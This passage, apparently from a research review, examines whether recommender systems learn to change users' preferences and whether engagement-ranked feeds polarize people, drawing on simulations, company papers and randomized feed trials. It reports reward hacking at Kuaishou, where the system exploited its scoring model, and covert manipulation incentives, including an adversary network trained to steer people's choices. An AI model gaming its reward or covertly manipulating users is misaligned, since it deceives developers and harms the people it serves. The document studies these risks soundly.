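Agents trained in the ordinary way, on the current round only, did defect. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With a large enough population, the agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still learned only from its current round. This happened because the outer loop kept agents whose earlier choices happened to make their later rounds easier.

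Even without the outer loop, a supposedly myopic Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it tended to be cooperating when it received the good scores that followed earlier cooperation. It therefore overestimated the value of cooperating.

The A/B tests that companies use to choose between rankers resemble this outer loop. The game can't show whether tests on actual platforms run long enough to favour rankers that change people.

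Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that users become more interested in any topic the system shows them, and more loyal to the platform when they like what they see. Adding the outer loop made the system's predictions more accurate, and also made users' interests drift faster and further. This happened only in systems that were already more than 60% accurate. In less accurate systems, drift was lower with the outer loop. The researchers stress that they built the drift into the simulation, and that their finding is about how much the training procedure adds to it.

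In the same simulation, the platform usually ended up with only one type of user after a few hundred steps, because the other types had stopped visiting. So a feed can also get users who are easier to engage without changing anybody's preferences. A survey of the platform's average user would show a shift whether people had changed or left.

Preferences can also drift without any incentive to change them. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume that people move toward items they like and away from items they dislike. They prove that a system can then get close to the best possible ratings by finding any item the user mildly likes and recommending it repeatedly. In one version of the model, a user whose liking for an item starts at 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, reaches 0.91 after seeing it ten times. The system doesn't need to plan,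 and the user's preferences move toward whichever item it chose. The model leaves out boredom, which other researchers have found sets in quickly when recommendations are too similar.

### Extreme opinions and users who resist

More recent models place these users in social networks, where they influence one another as well as respond to the feed. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025) reviews earlier models of this feedback. In one, a recommender made opinions more extreme, and the more extreme opinions increased engagement, which sped up the process.

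Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model the recommender as a controller that, like a thermostat, keeps adjusting to what it controls, in this case users' opinions. Its objective rewards engagement and subtracts penalties for polarization and for moving opinions far from where they would have gone without recommendations. Opinions settle down when the weights on these terms satisfy certain conditions, but when the weight on engagement is too high, the supposedly optimal policy can make opinions unstable.

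*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) looks more closely at the second case. Roughly, once engagement outweighs the penalties, pushing opinions further can always raise the score. There may then be no best recommendation, and maximizing the score no longer guarantees stable opinions. If real feeds worked like this, a small penalty for polarization might achieve very little, because its effect depends on its size relative to the reward for engagement. But the mechanism depends on extreme opinions producing more engagement, which can't be established mathematically.

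Many models also have users who accept whatever the feed gives them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) compares such users with more cautious ones. A user who always clicks ends up with a weighted average of their initial opinion and the one the system recommends. A user who clicks less as their opinion drifts can keep the drift within a limit and still enjoy some of the content. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) extends this to users whose friends also influence them, and works out when they are better off clicking less even though they see less content.

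This kind of resistance would shrink the incentive in the toy model, because the system would lose later clicks as well as the immediate 0.1 when it shows an extreme post. But users can resist this way only if they notice their opinions drifting.

### Taking the incentive away

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes building the counterfactual test into training by scoring each action as though the user's preferences would follow some default course whatever the system did. In the first version of the toy model, such a system would show calm posts because they would score 5.0 clicks, against 4.0 for the alternative.

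In their illustration, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 point. The short way is worth 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The modified agent takes the long way, because its training treats the person's position as fixed, so pushing gains nothing. If the person falls in for some other reason, the modified agent takes the short way. A recommender that worked like this would still respond when a user became interested in politics on their own.

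Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt a related proposal to reward the system according to a separate model of the user's preferences. They argue that nobody yet knows how to build a detailed enough model, or how to distinguish a change the feed caused from one that would have happened anyway. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty. Beyond a single step, experiments can't measure the quantity their method needs, so the designer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

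Even if the method works perfectly, it removes only the incentive to change users. In the version of the toy model where moderate users already prefer extreme posts, it changes nothing. When Farquhar and colleagues reran Krueger's simulated recommender, their method slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy but didn't stop it. Even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some drift.

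They conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its side effects are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly robust to such side effects, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them, but add that proving such robustness is an open problem. Krueger and colleagues had instead tried repeatedly moving each learner to another copy of the environment so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in their simple tests but not in the recommender simulation.

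Designers could also aim directly to keep users' preferences stable. Dean and Morgenstern designed an algorithm that mixes items so that their effects on a user's preferences roughly cancel out, provided the catalogue is varied enough. But a feed that kept people's tastes from ever changing would have a different fault.

In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, ask whether any objective avoids these problems. Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he became a believer. He rates the first one the system shows him at −100, then becomes a believer and rates each later one at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings at the time he gives them, it gets a higher total by converting him when there are at least three steps.

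A more general theorem covers situations where a person can change once and never change back. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a system with a long enough horizon will bring the change about. The toy model would meet this condition if a single extreme post were certain to change the user, since the average reward would be 0.8 after the change and at most 0.5 without it. Shortening the horizon can remove such an incentive, but it can also hide the bad long-term effects of other kinds of influence, such as clickbait.

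Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each. If only Bob's final preferences count, converting him is worthwhile even over a single step. If only his initial preferences count, the system won't convert him if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer it will keep him one, even if he later has doubts. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related point that trying only to satisfy the preferences people express gives no way to distinguish a system that respects people from one that has shaped what they want.

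Two of the eight are the researchers' own proposals. One forbids the system from altering the natural course of a person's preferences, and in most of their examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing. The other accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In Bob's case, it also allows only doing nothing. It isn't clear what doing nothing would mean for a feed, which has to show posts in some order. A chronological or random feed may be the nearest equivalent, but either would still influence its readers.

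## Do the systems in use learn to change preferences?

Simulations can't settle premise 3, the claim that deployed systems have learned to change their users' preferences. Companies' accounts of their own systems and experiments that tried to steer real people are better evidence.

### What companies have published

A system that changes people now to get clicks later needs some way to connect the change to the clicks. Reinforcement learning is one way, and several companies have described using it. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) explains how Facebook uses it to decide whether to send a notification. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube component that picks candidate videos, and *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of a method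 called SlateQ on YouTube's homepage ranker.

Some newer systems are generative, which means they produce the code of an item to show much as a chatbot produces words. The *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. *AIGQ* (2026) describes another, which suggests search queries on the homepage of the Chinese shopping site Taobao.

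| System | Action | Reward | Time horizon | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications | Send or drop a notification | Activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent | Long-term, length not given | "Significant", no figure |
| YouTube candidate generator | Pick videos to pass to the ranker | User activity on the video, or zero if the user doesn't click | 4 to 10 hours | 0.85% more viewing time |
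| YouTube homepage (SlateQ) | Choose and order videos | Engagement | A fixed number of days, figure not given | More engagement time, shown only on a chart |
| Kuaishou (OneRec) | Generate a video to show | Predicted score combining views, likes and other responses | One recommendation | 0.26% and 0.22% more time in its two apps |
| Taobao (AIGQ) | Suggest a search query | Click rate | Immediate | 3.73% higher seven-day retention for the whole system |

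Facebook's system replaced a weighted formula like X's. Gauci and colleagues wanted to capture effects that appear long after a notification or that nobody can trace to it. The new system estimates the total future reward from sending a notification and from dropping it, and sends it when the difference is large enough. Engineers had that threshold adjust automatically to keep the mix of sending and dropping close to the old system's. In a live test, the new system performed about as well as the old one at first, then better as engineers retrained it daily on data from its own decisions.

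A version of the notification system for people who run Facebook pages was trained on several weeks of data, so it could learn which of them would stay active if it kept notifying them. This kind of training rewards a system for making people more active, which it could do by getting them into a habit. But a system that can only send or drop a notification has little ability to change what people like.

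YouTube's candidate generator has more scope because it chooses among millions of videos. Its algorithm, REINFORCE, makes a recommendation more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. It counts only reward within a window of 4 to 10 hours, so it can credit a video for starting an evening's viewing but not for a change in taste that increases reward next month. The 0.85% gain came from training the new version to account for YouTube showing a page of videos at once. Both versions in that test used the same window, so the gain doesn't show that the long window helped. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that YouTube's successive improvements don't add up to one large gain, because each became the baseline for the next.

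Minmin Chen, who led the work, described it more ambitiously: "We can really lead the users towards a different state". Chen contrasted this with recommending familiar content. Ditum (2019) quoted the remark with alarm in *How YouTube's algorithms to keep us watching are helping to radicalise viewers*. "State" is a technical term in reinforcement learning, and in YouTube's system it is a list of numbers that represents the system's estimate of a user's interests, based largely on what the user has watched. A user whose state has changed may have acquired a new taste, or may have found something unfamiliar that suits an old one.

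SlateQ is the clearest test of a longer horizon. Ie and colleagues kept the production ranker's neural network design and inputs but changed what it predicted. The old ranker predicted the immediate engagement a video would produce. The new one added the engagement it expected on later visits, giving less weight to more distant ones. In a three-week test on a real platform, users who got the new ranker had more engagement time per session than the control group. The ranker may have learned to avoid clickbait, introduce people to channels with many more videos, encourage a habit or change people's tastes. Any of these would raise engagement, so the result doesn't show which one happened.

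### Reinforcement learning with a short horizon

OneRec also uses reinforcement learning, but the score it trains on doesn't depend on anything the user does after the recommended video. For each user in a small sample, the system generates 512 candidate videos. A separate model scores each one by predicting whether that user will watch it, like it, comment on it and so on, and training then makes the system more likely to generate the high-scoring ones.

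Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, that several recent systems, such as OneRec, learn to agree with the existing ranker rather than to increase long-term reward. They add that companies typically train recommenders on immediate feedback such as clicks. Together with X's largely myopic ranker, this is the main evidence against premise 3, because such systems are not rewarded for later clicks.

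Matveev and colleagues' music recommender looks ahead, but only to the end of a listening session. It earns 1 point when the listener likes a track and another 0.1 when they play it to the end. Each step into the future reduces a reward by 10%, so a like ten tracks later is worth about 0.35. They estimate from recorded data that this works better than ordinary training, but they report no live test.

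At Kuaishou, reinforcement learning went wrong in a different way. In one comparison, training on the system's own latest choices raised the predicted chance that users would watch by 5.6%, but the time they spent in the app by only 0.04%. Zhou and colleagues blame "slight reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. The system had learned to exploit weaknesses in the model that scored it. This is misalignment with the developer's goals, and it can happen without changing users' preferences.

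Other researchers linked to Kuaishou have tried to reward long-run effects directly. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, a 2023 paper, targets user retention. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) trains a reward model on pairs of user histories. If one user goes from visiting rarely to visiting often and another goes the opposite way, a person or a program marks the first history as better. The reward model learns to score individual recommendations so that the better history gets the higher total, and the recommender then trains on those scores. Xue and colleagues tested the method on three tasks built from a dataset they collected. They treat rising activity as a sign of satisfaction, but a user who is becoming addicted would produce the same history, and this reward would favour whatever recommendations led there.

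### Is the gain large enough to find?

Freitas-Groff doubted that current systems gain anything detectable from changing people, given the noise and the larger gain from matching their present tastes.

Random variation in clicks can be much larger than the effect of a single post. In the weak version of the toy model, an extreme post has a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising a user's click rate from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected gain over the next 333 posts is 0.001 × 0.3 × 333, or about 0.1 of a click. But the number of clicks a user makes on 333 posts varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 9. An experiment that showed one such post to half of its users and none to the rest would need about 67,000 people in each half for the expected difference to be twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for telling an effect from chance.

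A platform can't run that experiment for every video and every kind of user. The logs it trains on are harder to interpret. Each user sees hundreds of items, and the effect of any one may come days later, so if someone starts visiting more often, the company can't tell which recommendation was responsible. Xue and colleagues give this as the main obstacle to training for retention.

Neural networks can partly overcome this by pooling evidence from similar videos and similar users. That should help them find strong, common effects, such as a series that keeps people watching to the end. A slow change in someone's politics would be much harder to detect, since it builds up over many posts and varies from person to person.

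Freitas-Groff's point about matching also has some support, since better matching still produces gains. Giving OneRec a fuller record of each user raised its predicted preference score by 29%. But a company can both match users' tastes and change them. SlateQ gained something from a longer horizon with the same network design and information about users. If a system could find a small gain from changing people, it could add that to a large gain from matching them.

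### Selection without planning

Noise is a weaker objection to premise 3 when the learning happens in A/B tests, because they compare whole systems across very large groups. Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of the traffic in feeds with 400 million daily users. At that scale, Zhou and colleagues consider a 0.1% difference in time spent in the app statistically significant, and a 0.01% difference in a seven-day measure of user lifetime.

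Companies often look at retention in these tests, even when they train the model on something more immediate. Taobao's query recommender gets its reward from clicks, but the company also checked how many users came back within seven days. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that in a week-long test at Kwai Brazil, a new version raised usage time by 0.37% and the number of users who came back after seven days by 0.19%. *HGenPush* (2026) reports that a new notification system at Kuaishou raised the number of daily users by 0.126%.

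Suppose a company tests two myopic rankers that predict clicks equally well. By chance in training, one of them shows slightly more serial dramas, and its users come to like them and return more often. So the company keeps that ranker and trains the next one on its logs, where serial dramas now get more clicks. The company has selected the ranker that changed its users' preferences, even though neither ranker planned to change them.

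*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) suggests that retraining and tuning could push systems toward manipulative long-term strategies in this way, even without reinforcement learning. The earlier experiments with population-based training showed that such an outer loop can reward effects that individual learners ignore. On a real platform, though, a version can also win because it loads faster or has better search results, so a rise in retention doesn't show that anyone's tastes changed.

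Companies have also begun to automate this outer loop. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes settings for a short-video shopping feed and uses the results of live tests to choose the next ones. The agent raised sales value by 4.8% without harming the other measures the company monitored. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes agents that revise the recommendation models, with live tests of some of the results. Such agents can try more variants than human engineers can, and they keep a record of what worked. That makes selection for long-run effects more plausible, especially if the company tells the agent to raise retention.

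### Steering people in the laboratory

Even if a system has an incentive to change people, it may not be able to. Laboratory experiments show that machines can influence what people choose and how they rate things, at least briefly.

Adomavicius and colleagues tested whether predicted ratings influence people's own ratings in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013). In three laboratory experiments, people watched television programmes or read jokes and then rated them. Beforehand, they saw a rating that supposedly came from a recommender system but that the researchers had set or altered. People's own ratings moved toward the number they had seen, roughly in proportion to the alteration. The effect depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they weren't just repeating the number they saw.

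This is an anchoring effect, in which a number that people see first pulls their later judgement toward it. It shows that people's reports of how much they liked something can be changed, but the experiments measured those reports shortly after showing the number. Carroll, Chan and colleagues add that a recommendation algorithm usually can't falsify the ratings it shows. It influences people through which items it shows and in what order.

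In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Human Decision-Making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) gave a machine more control. They recorded people doing a simple task and trained a neural network to imitate their choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to steer that network toward a chosen behaviour. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people.

In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options, and before each choice the adversary decided which options would earn a reward. It had to assign 25 rewards to each option over 100 rounds, so neither was better overall. It was trained to make people prefer one of them, and it learned to reward that target option when people were likely to choose it and the other option when people were unlikely to choose it. People chose the target about 70% of the time. In another task, people had to press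 a button for one symbol and hold back for a different one. When the adversary controlled the order of the symbols, people made almost 25% more errors than when the order was random.

A platform could use a similar method. Companies have records of people's choices, and Matveev and colleagues already train a model on such records to simulate how listeners will respond. But the people in the first task wanted rewards throughout, and the adversary only misled them about where the rewards were. When the task ended, there was no sign that they valued one option for its own sake. The adversary changed their beliefs and behaviour, whereas Russell's claim is about a shift in preferences. The adversary also controlled everything in the task, while someone who uses a feed has friends, other apps and years of settled tastes.

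To show a lasting preference shift, an experiment would have to measure people's choices again after the steering had stopped, preferably in a different setting. It would also have to distinguish people whose tastes had changed from people who had found a channel that suited the tastes they already had.

### When does influence count as manipulation?

Russell says that algorithms have learned to manipulate people, which is a stronger claim than that they influence people. A 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues sets out four criteria that a definition of manipulation might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It doesn't settle on a single definition, because each criterion causes problems.

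Any system that maximizes engagement over many steps is likely to have an incentive to influence its users, since its later rewards depend on the user's state. But it may never learn to do so, because it lacks the data or capacity to find the right strategy.

Carroll and colleagues use intent to fill that gap. They say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects an objective. They don't mean that the system has a mind, and they say that designers remain responsible for what it does. The criterion separates a systematic strategy from an accident, such as showing a harmful item while trying things at random.

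Influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. If they know about the influence, it is persuasion when they accept it and coercion when they don't. Harm means, roughly, that people end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. A tutoring system that encourages a student to like mathematics has an incentive to influence the student and may do so covertly, but few people would object.

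The published systems most clearly meet the incentive criterion. SlateQ and Facebook's notification system both maximize a total that depends on users' later behaviour. The systems are probably also covert, since few users know which rewards a feed is designed to increase or how it does so. Intent is harder to establish. SlateQ estimates the future value of each video, which is a form of planning, but its estimates don't distinguish between a video that is valuable because it changes the user's tastes and one that is valuable because it introduces a good channel. Harm depends on what users would have wanted without the system, which the engagement figures don't measure.

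Clickbait and angry posts may be the best candidates for manipulation in existing systems. Carroll and colleagues point out that a ranker could learn that sensational wording or anger gets clicks and promote such posts for that reason, and platforms have had to demote both. They count this as some evidence that real systems may have learned manipulative behaviour, though posts that attract angry replies could also spread for other reasons. Such manipulation would work in a single step, exploiting how people already respond without needing to change their preferences. Reducing clickbait was part of the reason for moving to longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues call this ironic, because longer horizons allow slower kinds of manipulation that are harder to detect.

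### What would settle it

In 2022, Russell, Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". A year later, Carroll, Chan and colleagues still found no agreed definition of manipulation and no reliable tools for measuring it. They concluded that nobody could rule out that systems had learned to manipulate people unintentionally. Kuaishou and Taobao have since reported gains in time spent, clicks, visits and sales, but all of these can rise while people's tastes stay the same.

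A platform could find out much more by extending a test like SlateQ's. It would ask users what they want from the feed, then randomly assign them to a myopic ranker or a long-horizon one. After several months, it would give everyone the same feed and keep measuring what they chose. If the difference between the groups disappeared at once, the long-horizon ranker had probably just been better at choosing items. If it lasted, the ranker had changed something about its users. Telling some of the myopic group about the channels the long-horizon ranker had promoted would help to show whether users' tastes had changed or they had only learned about new channels. The platform would also need to follow people who left, since departures can look like a shift in tastes.

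Evidence that a system had shifted users' preferences wouldn't be enough to establish premise 3, which also requires that the system chose its recommendations because they would shift those preferences. To find out, researchers would need to apply the counterfactual test to the real ranker by retraining it as if users couldn't change. Only the company that runs the ranker has the logs and models to do that properly, and it has a reason not to try, since a finding of manipulation would damage its reputation. The scoring weights that X has published can't show what a trained model has learned about changing people.

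Deciding whether a shift was harmful would take another kind of data. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest asking people in advance how they want to change, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month. The platform could ask afterwards whether they approve of the change. People may approve because the feed has altered their standards, so the earlier answer matters too.

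## Do feed algorithms make people more extreme?

Premise 4 of Russell's argument, that the changes make people more extreme, is easier to test than premise 3 because researchers don't need to know what a system has learned. They can change the feeds of randomly chosen users, leave the others alone, and compare the two groups' opinions afterwards.

Most of these trials measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel toward their own political side than toward the other. Researchers usually ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. They report many results in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people in a study differ from one another. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile.

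### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known trials took place around the 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics to alter the feeds of users who had agreed to take part. The academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block the results.

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feeds to chronological ones for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The switch did not significantly change their affective polarization, their positions on issues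 or their political knowledge. The researchers concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects" (quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves*, 2023).

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, though, and some of their effects might cancel out. More political content could push people apart, for example, while fewer uncivil posts bring them together.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the idea that social media creates echo chambers, in which people mostly hear from others who agree with them. Among all active adult users in the US, the median user got 50.4% of their content from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. But only 6.9%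 of what the median user saw was about politics.

The trial also lasted three months and covered 23,377 Facebook users. For half of them, the researchers ranked all content from like-minded sources lower in the feed, whether or not it was political. Such content made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The share from sources on the other political side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the share of uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81%.

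The researchers then compared the two groups on eight measures, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight differences were 0.03 standard deviations or smaller. The eighth, which measured how closely people's votes and views of candidates matched their ideology, was 0.056 and less certain, and suggested slightly more partisan consistency among people who had seen less like-minded content. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any measure, and they found no significant effect in any of 272 subgroup tests.

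These null results are strong but limited in scope. Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it, because they thought it unethical to risk polarizing people. They point out that increasing it might polarize people even if reducing it doesn't make them less polarized. They also could not measure how years of Facebook use had already affected participants.

### Emergency changes during the trial

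Guess and colleagues' comparison feed also changed during the trial. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes.

Bagchi and colleagues used another dataset from Meta and found that the share of views of news links that went to untrustworthy sites fell by around 24% in a period that overlapped with the trial. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Much of that difference may therefore have come from emergency measures that Meta later withdrew.

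Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this insufficient because the comparison changed partway through the study. They add that a company that knows researchers are studying it could adjust its algorithm to look better, and that outsiders still don't know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

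The criticism applies most strongly to the finding about untrustworthy content. Its implications for the findings on attitudes are less clear. The trial began on 24 September, so participants had spent almost six weeks with different feeds before the drop that Bagchi and colleagues found, which started in early November. But the ranked feed was probably less inflammatory than usual for the rest of the trial, which would make any polarizing effect harder to detect. The trial by Nyhan and colleagues ran over the same dates, so it probably has the same problem.

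### Switching the algorithm on

Both of these trials took away part of a system that people were already using. The most informative study since then, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), also included people who had been avoiding the algorithm. In 2023, X users could choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. The study recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's involvement, and paid them to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer.

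Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. This gave the researchers two experiments. They could compare chronological-feed users who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off, and ranked-feed users who switched it off with those who left it on. About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always stuck to the feed they were given.

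The table shows the effect of each switch in standard deviations. In the four rows on policy and news, positive numbers mean more conservative views.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| View that criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
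| All policy and news views combined | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and affective polarization. Switching it off had no statistically significant effects, and a small sample can't explain this, because that experiment had three times as many people as the first.

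About 25% of the people who switched to the ranked feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small, equivalent to moving from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile, but it is not trivial for a seven-week change of settings on one app.

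To see what the algorithm was doing, the researchers gave some participants a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Posts in the ranked feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts made up 32.0% and 33.0%. The largest political difference was in who was posting. The share of posts from news organizations fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the ranked feed, while the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

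Republicans and independents account for most of the shift in views. Democrats' opinions hardly moved, although conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts they saw. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the study was too small to test such subgroups reliably.

### Why switching it off did nothing

The researchers attribute the asymmetry to people continuing to follow accounts they had found through the algorithm. They collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed at the end of the study. People who had switched the algorithm on were 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative political activists. People who had switched it off followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who had kept it on.

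Suppose, for example, that someone using the chronological feed follows 50 accounts, 5 of them conservative, and that all the accounts post equally often. Conservative accounts then supply 10% of the feed. The user tries the ranked feed and follows five conservative activists it shows. When the user returns to the chronological feed, conservative accounts supply 10 of every 55 posts, or 18%.

A long-term user of the ranked feed has probably already made these additions. Switching the algorithm off leaves them in place, so an experiment comparing this user with someone who kept it on will show little difference in how conservative their feeds are. Gauthier and colleagues estimated the effect by reconstructing what participants' chronological feeds would have contained at the end of the study. For people who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those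 feeds was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%.

If the explanation is right, the 2020 trials could have found no effect even if Facebook's algorithm had changed people's politics years earlier. They tested whether removing the algorithm undoes its effects, so we can't infer from Guess and colleagues' result what would have happened to users who had never had a ranked feed. Trials in which people stopped using a platform fit this explanation, because quitting removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization. In another, from 2020, leaving Facebook lowered net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the significance threshold set in advance.

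One reason for caution is that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the others in ways that nobody measured, such as a desire for control. They were somewhat older and more educated, and they used X more often, though adjusting for these differences didn't change the results. Another reason is that no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again, which would be the most direct test of whether its effects last.

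The explanation may also fit Facebook less well than X. Nyhan and colleagues write that social media feeds typically show only content from accounts people already follow, and such a feed is less likely to introduce users to new activists. They also found no sign that their results depended on how long people had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against a large early effect that then persists.

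Audits of Twitter give some support to the idea that early follows matter. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* used automated accounts that differed in the first account they followed, and that choice strongly affected what they saw later. Accounts that started with right-leaning sources stayed on the conservative side, while those that started with left-leaning sources drifted toward the centre. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, which used data from real people, the ranking boosted posts from far-left friends by about 22% for 51 far-left participants. For them, at least, the algorithm amplified views they already held.

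In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome calls the X trial one of the most rigorous independent experiments on feeds to date. He thinks the effect came from amplifying engaging posts that happened to be conservative, and that the same kind of ranking could push people in a different direction in another country. The timing could matter too. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates the switch from a ranked to a chronological feed. The switch raised engagement in about a third of the months simulated, although live trials have generally found ranked feeds more engaging. The simulation doesn't replicate the X trial or model people's opinions.

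### Reranking hostile posts

The trials so far compare one whole feed with another, or change which sources people see. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that instead changed how many hostile political posts people saw. The researchers used a language model to check each political post in a participant's X feed for eight kinds of content, such as partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as hostile. About a tenth of the posts participants normally saw were hostile by this definition.

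The trial ran in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants. A browser extension recorded their ordinary feeds for three days, then altered some of them for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts so far down the feed that the treatment group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. The treatment group then rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did. In the other experiment, with 529 people, the extension added hostile posts, and the treatment group rated the opposing party 2.5 degrees colder.

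Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each of these effects is as large as about three years of the long-run trend in American polarization. That is a lot for one week, but both estimates are imprecise, with ranges that start close to zero. The trial also can't show whether the change lasted. People felt less angry and sad while they scrolled the cleaner feed, but a survey after the trial found no significant difference in their emotions.

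This is good evidence that the content of a feed can polarize people, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking supplies more of that content than a chronological feed would. Another experiment on Twitter, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, suggests that it does. People felt worse about the other side right after reading posts chosen by engagement-based ranking than after reading posts from a chronological feed.

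Much longer trials have found smaller effects. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X between September 2024 and February 2025. They split 9,386 people between a control group and five new rankers. The first ranker moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up, the second also moved insults and outrage down, and the third added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum. The fourth replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of each party, and the fifth replaced them with ones that a language model expected to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats.

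Together, the rankers reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and of the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it has grown every two and a half years, on average, in the US over the past four decades. The rankers with the largest effects were the one that demoted outrage (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044). The rankers had no significant effect on support for partisan violence or on empathy for the other side.

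These numbers probably understate the effect a platform could have, because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. However, only 3,739 people answered the last survey, though those who dropped out didn't differ significantly from those who stayed.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Change to the feed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users | 3 months | Ranked to chronological | No significant change in attitudes |
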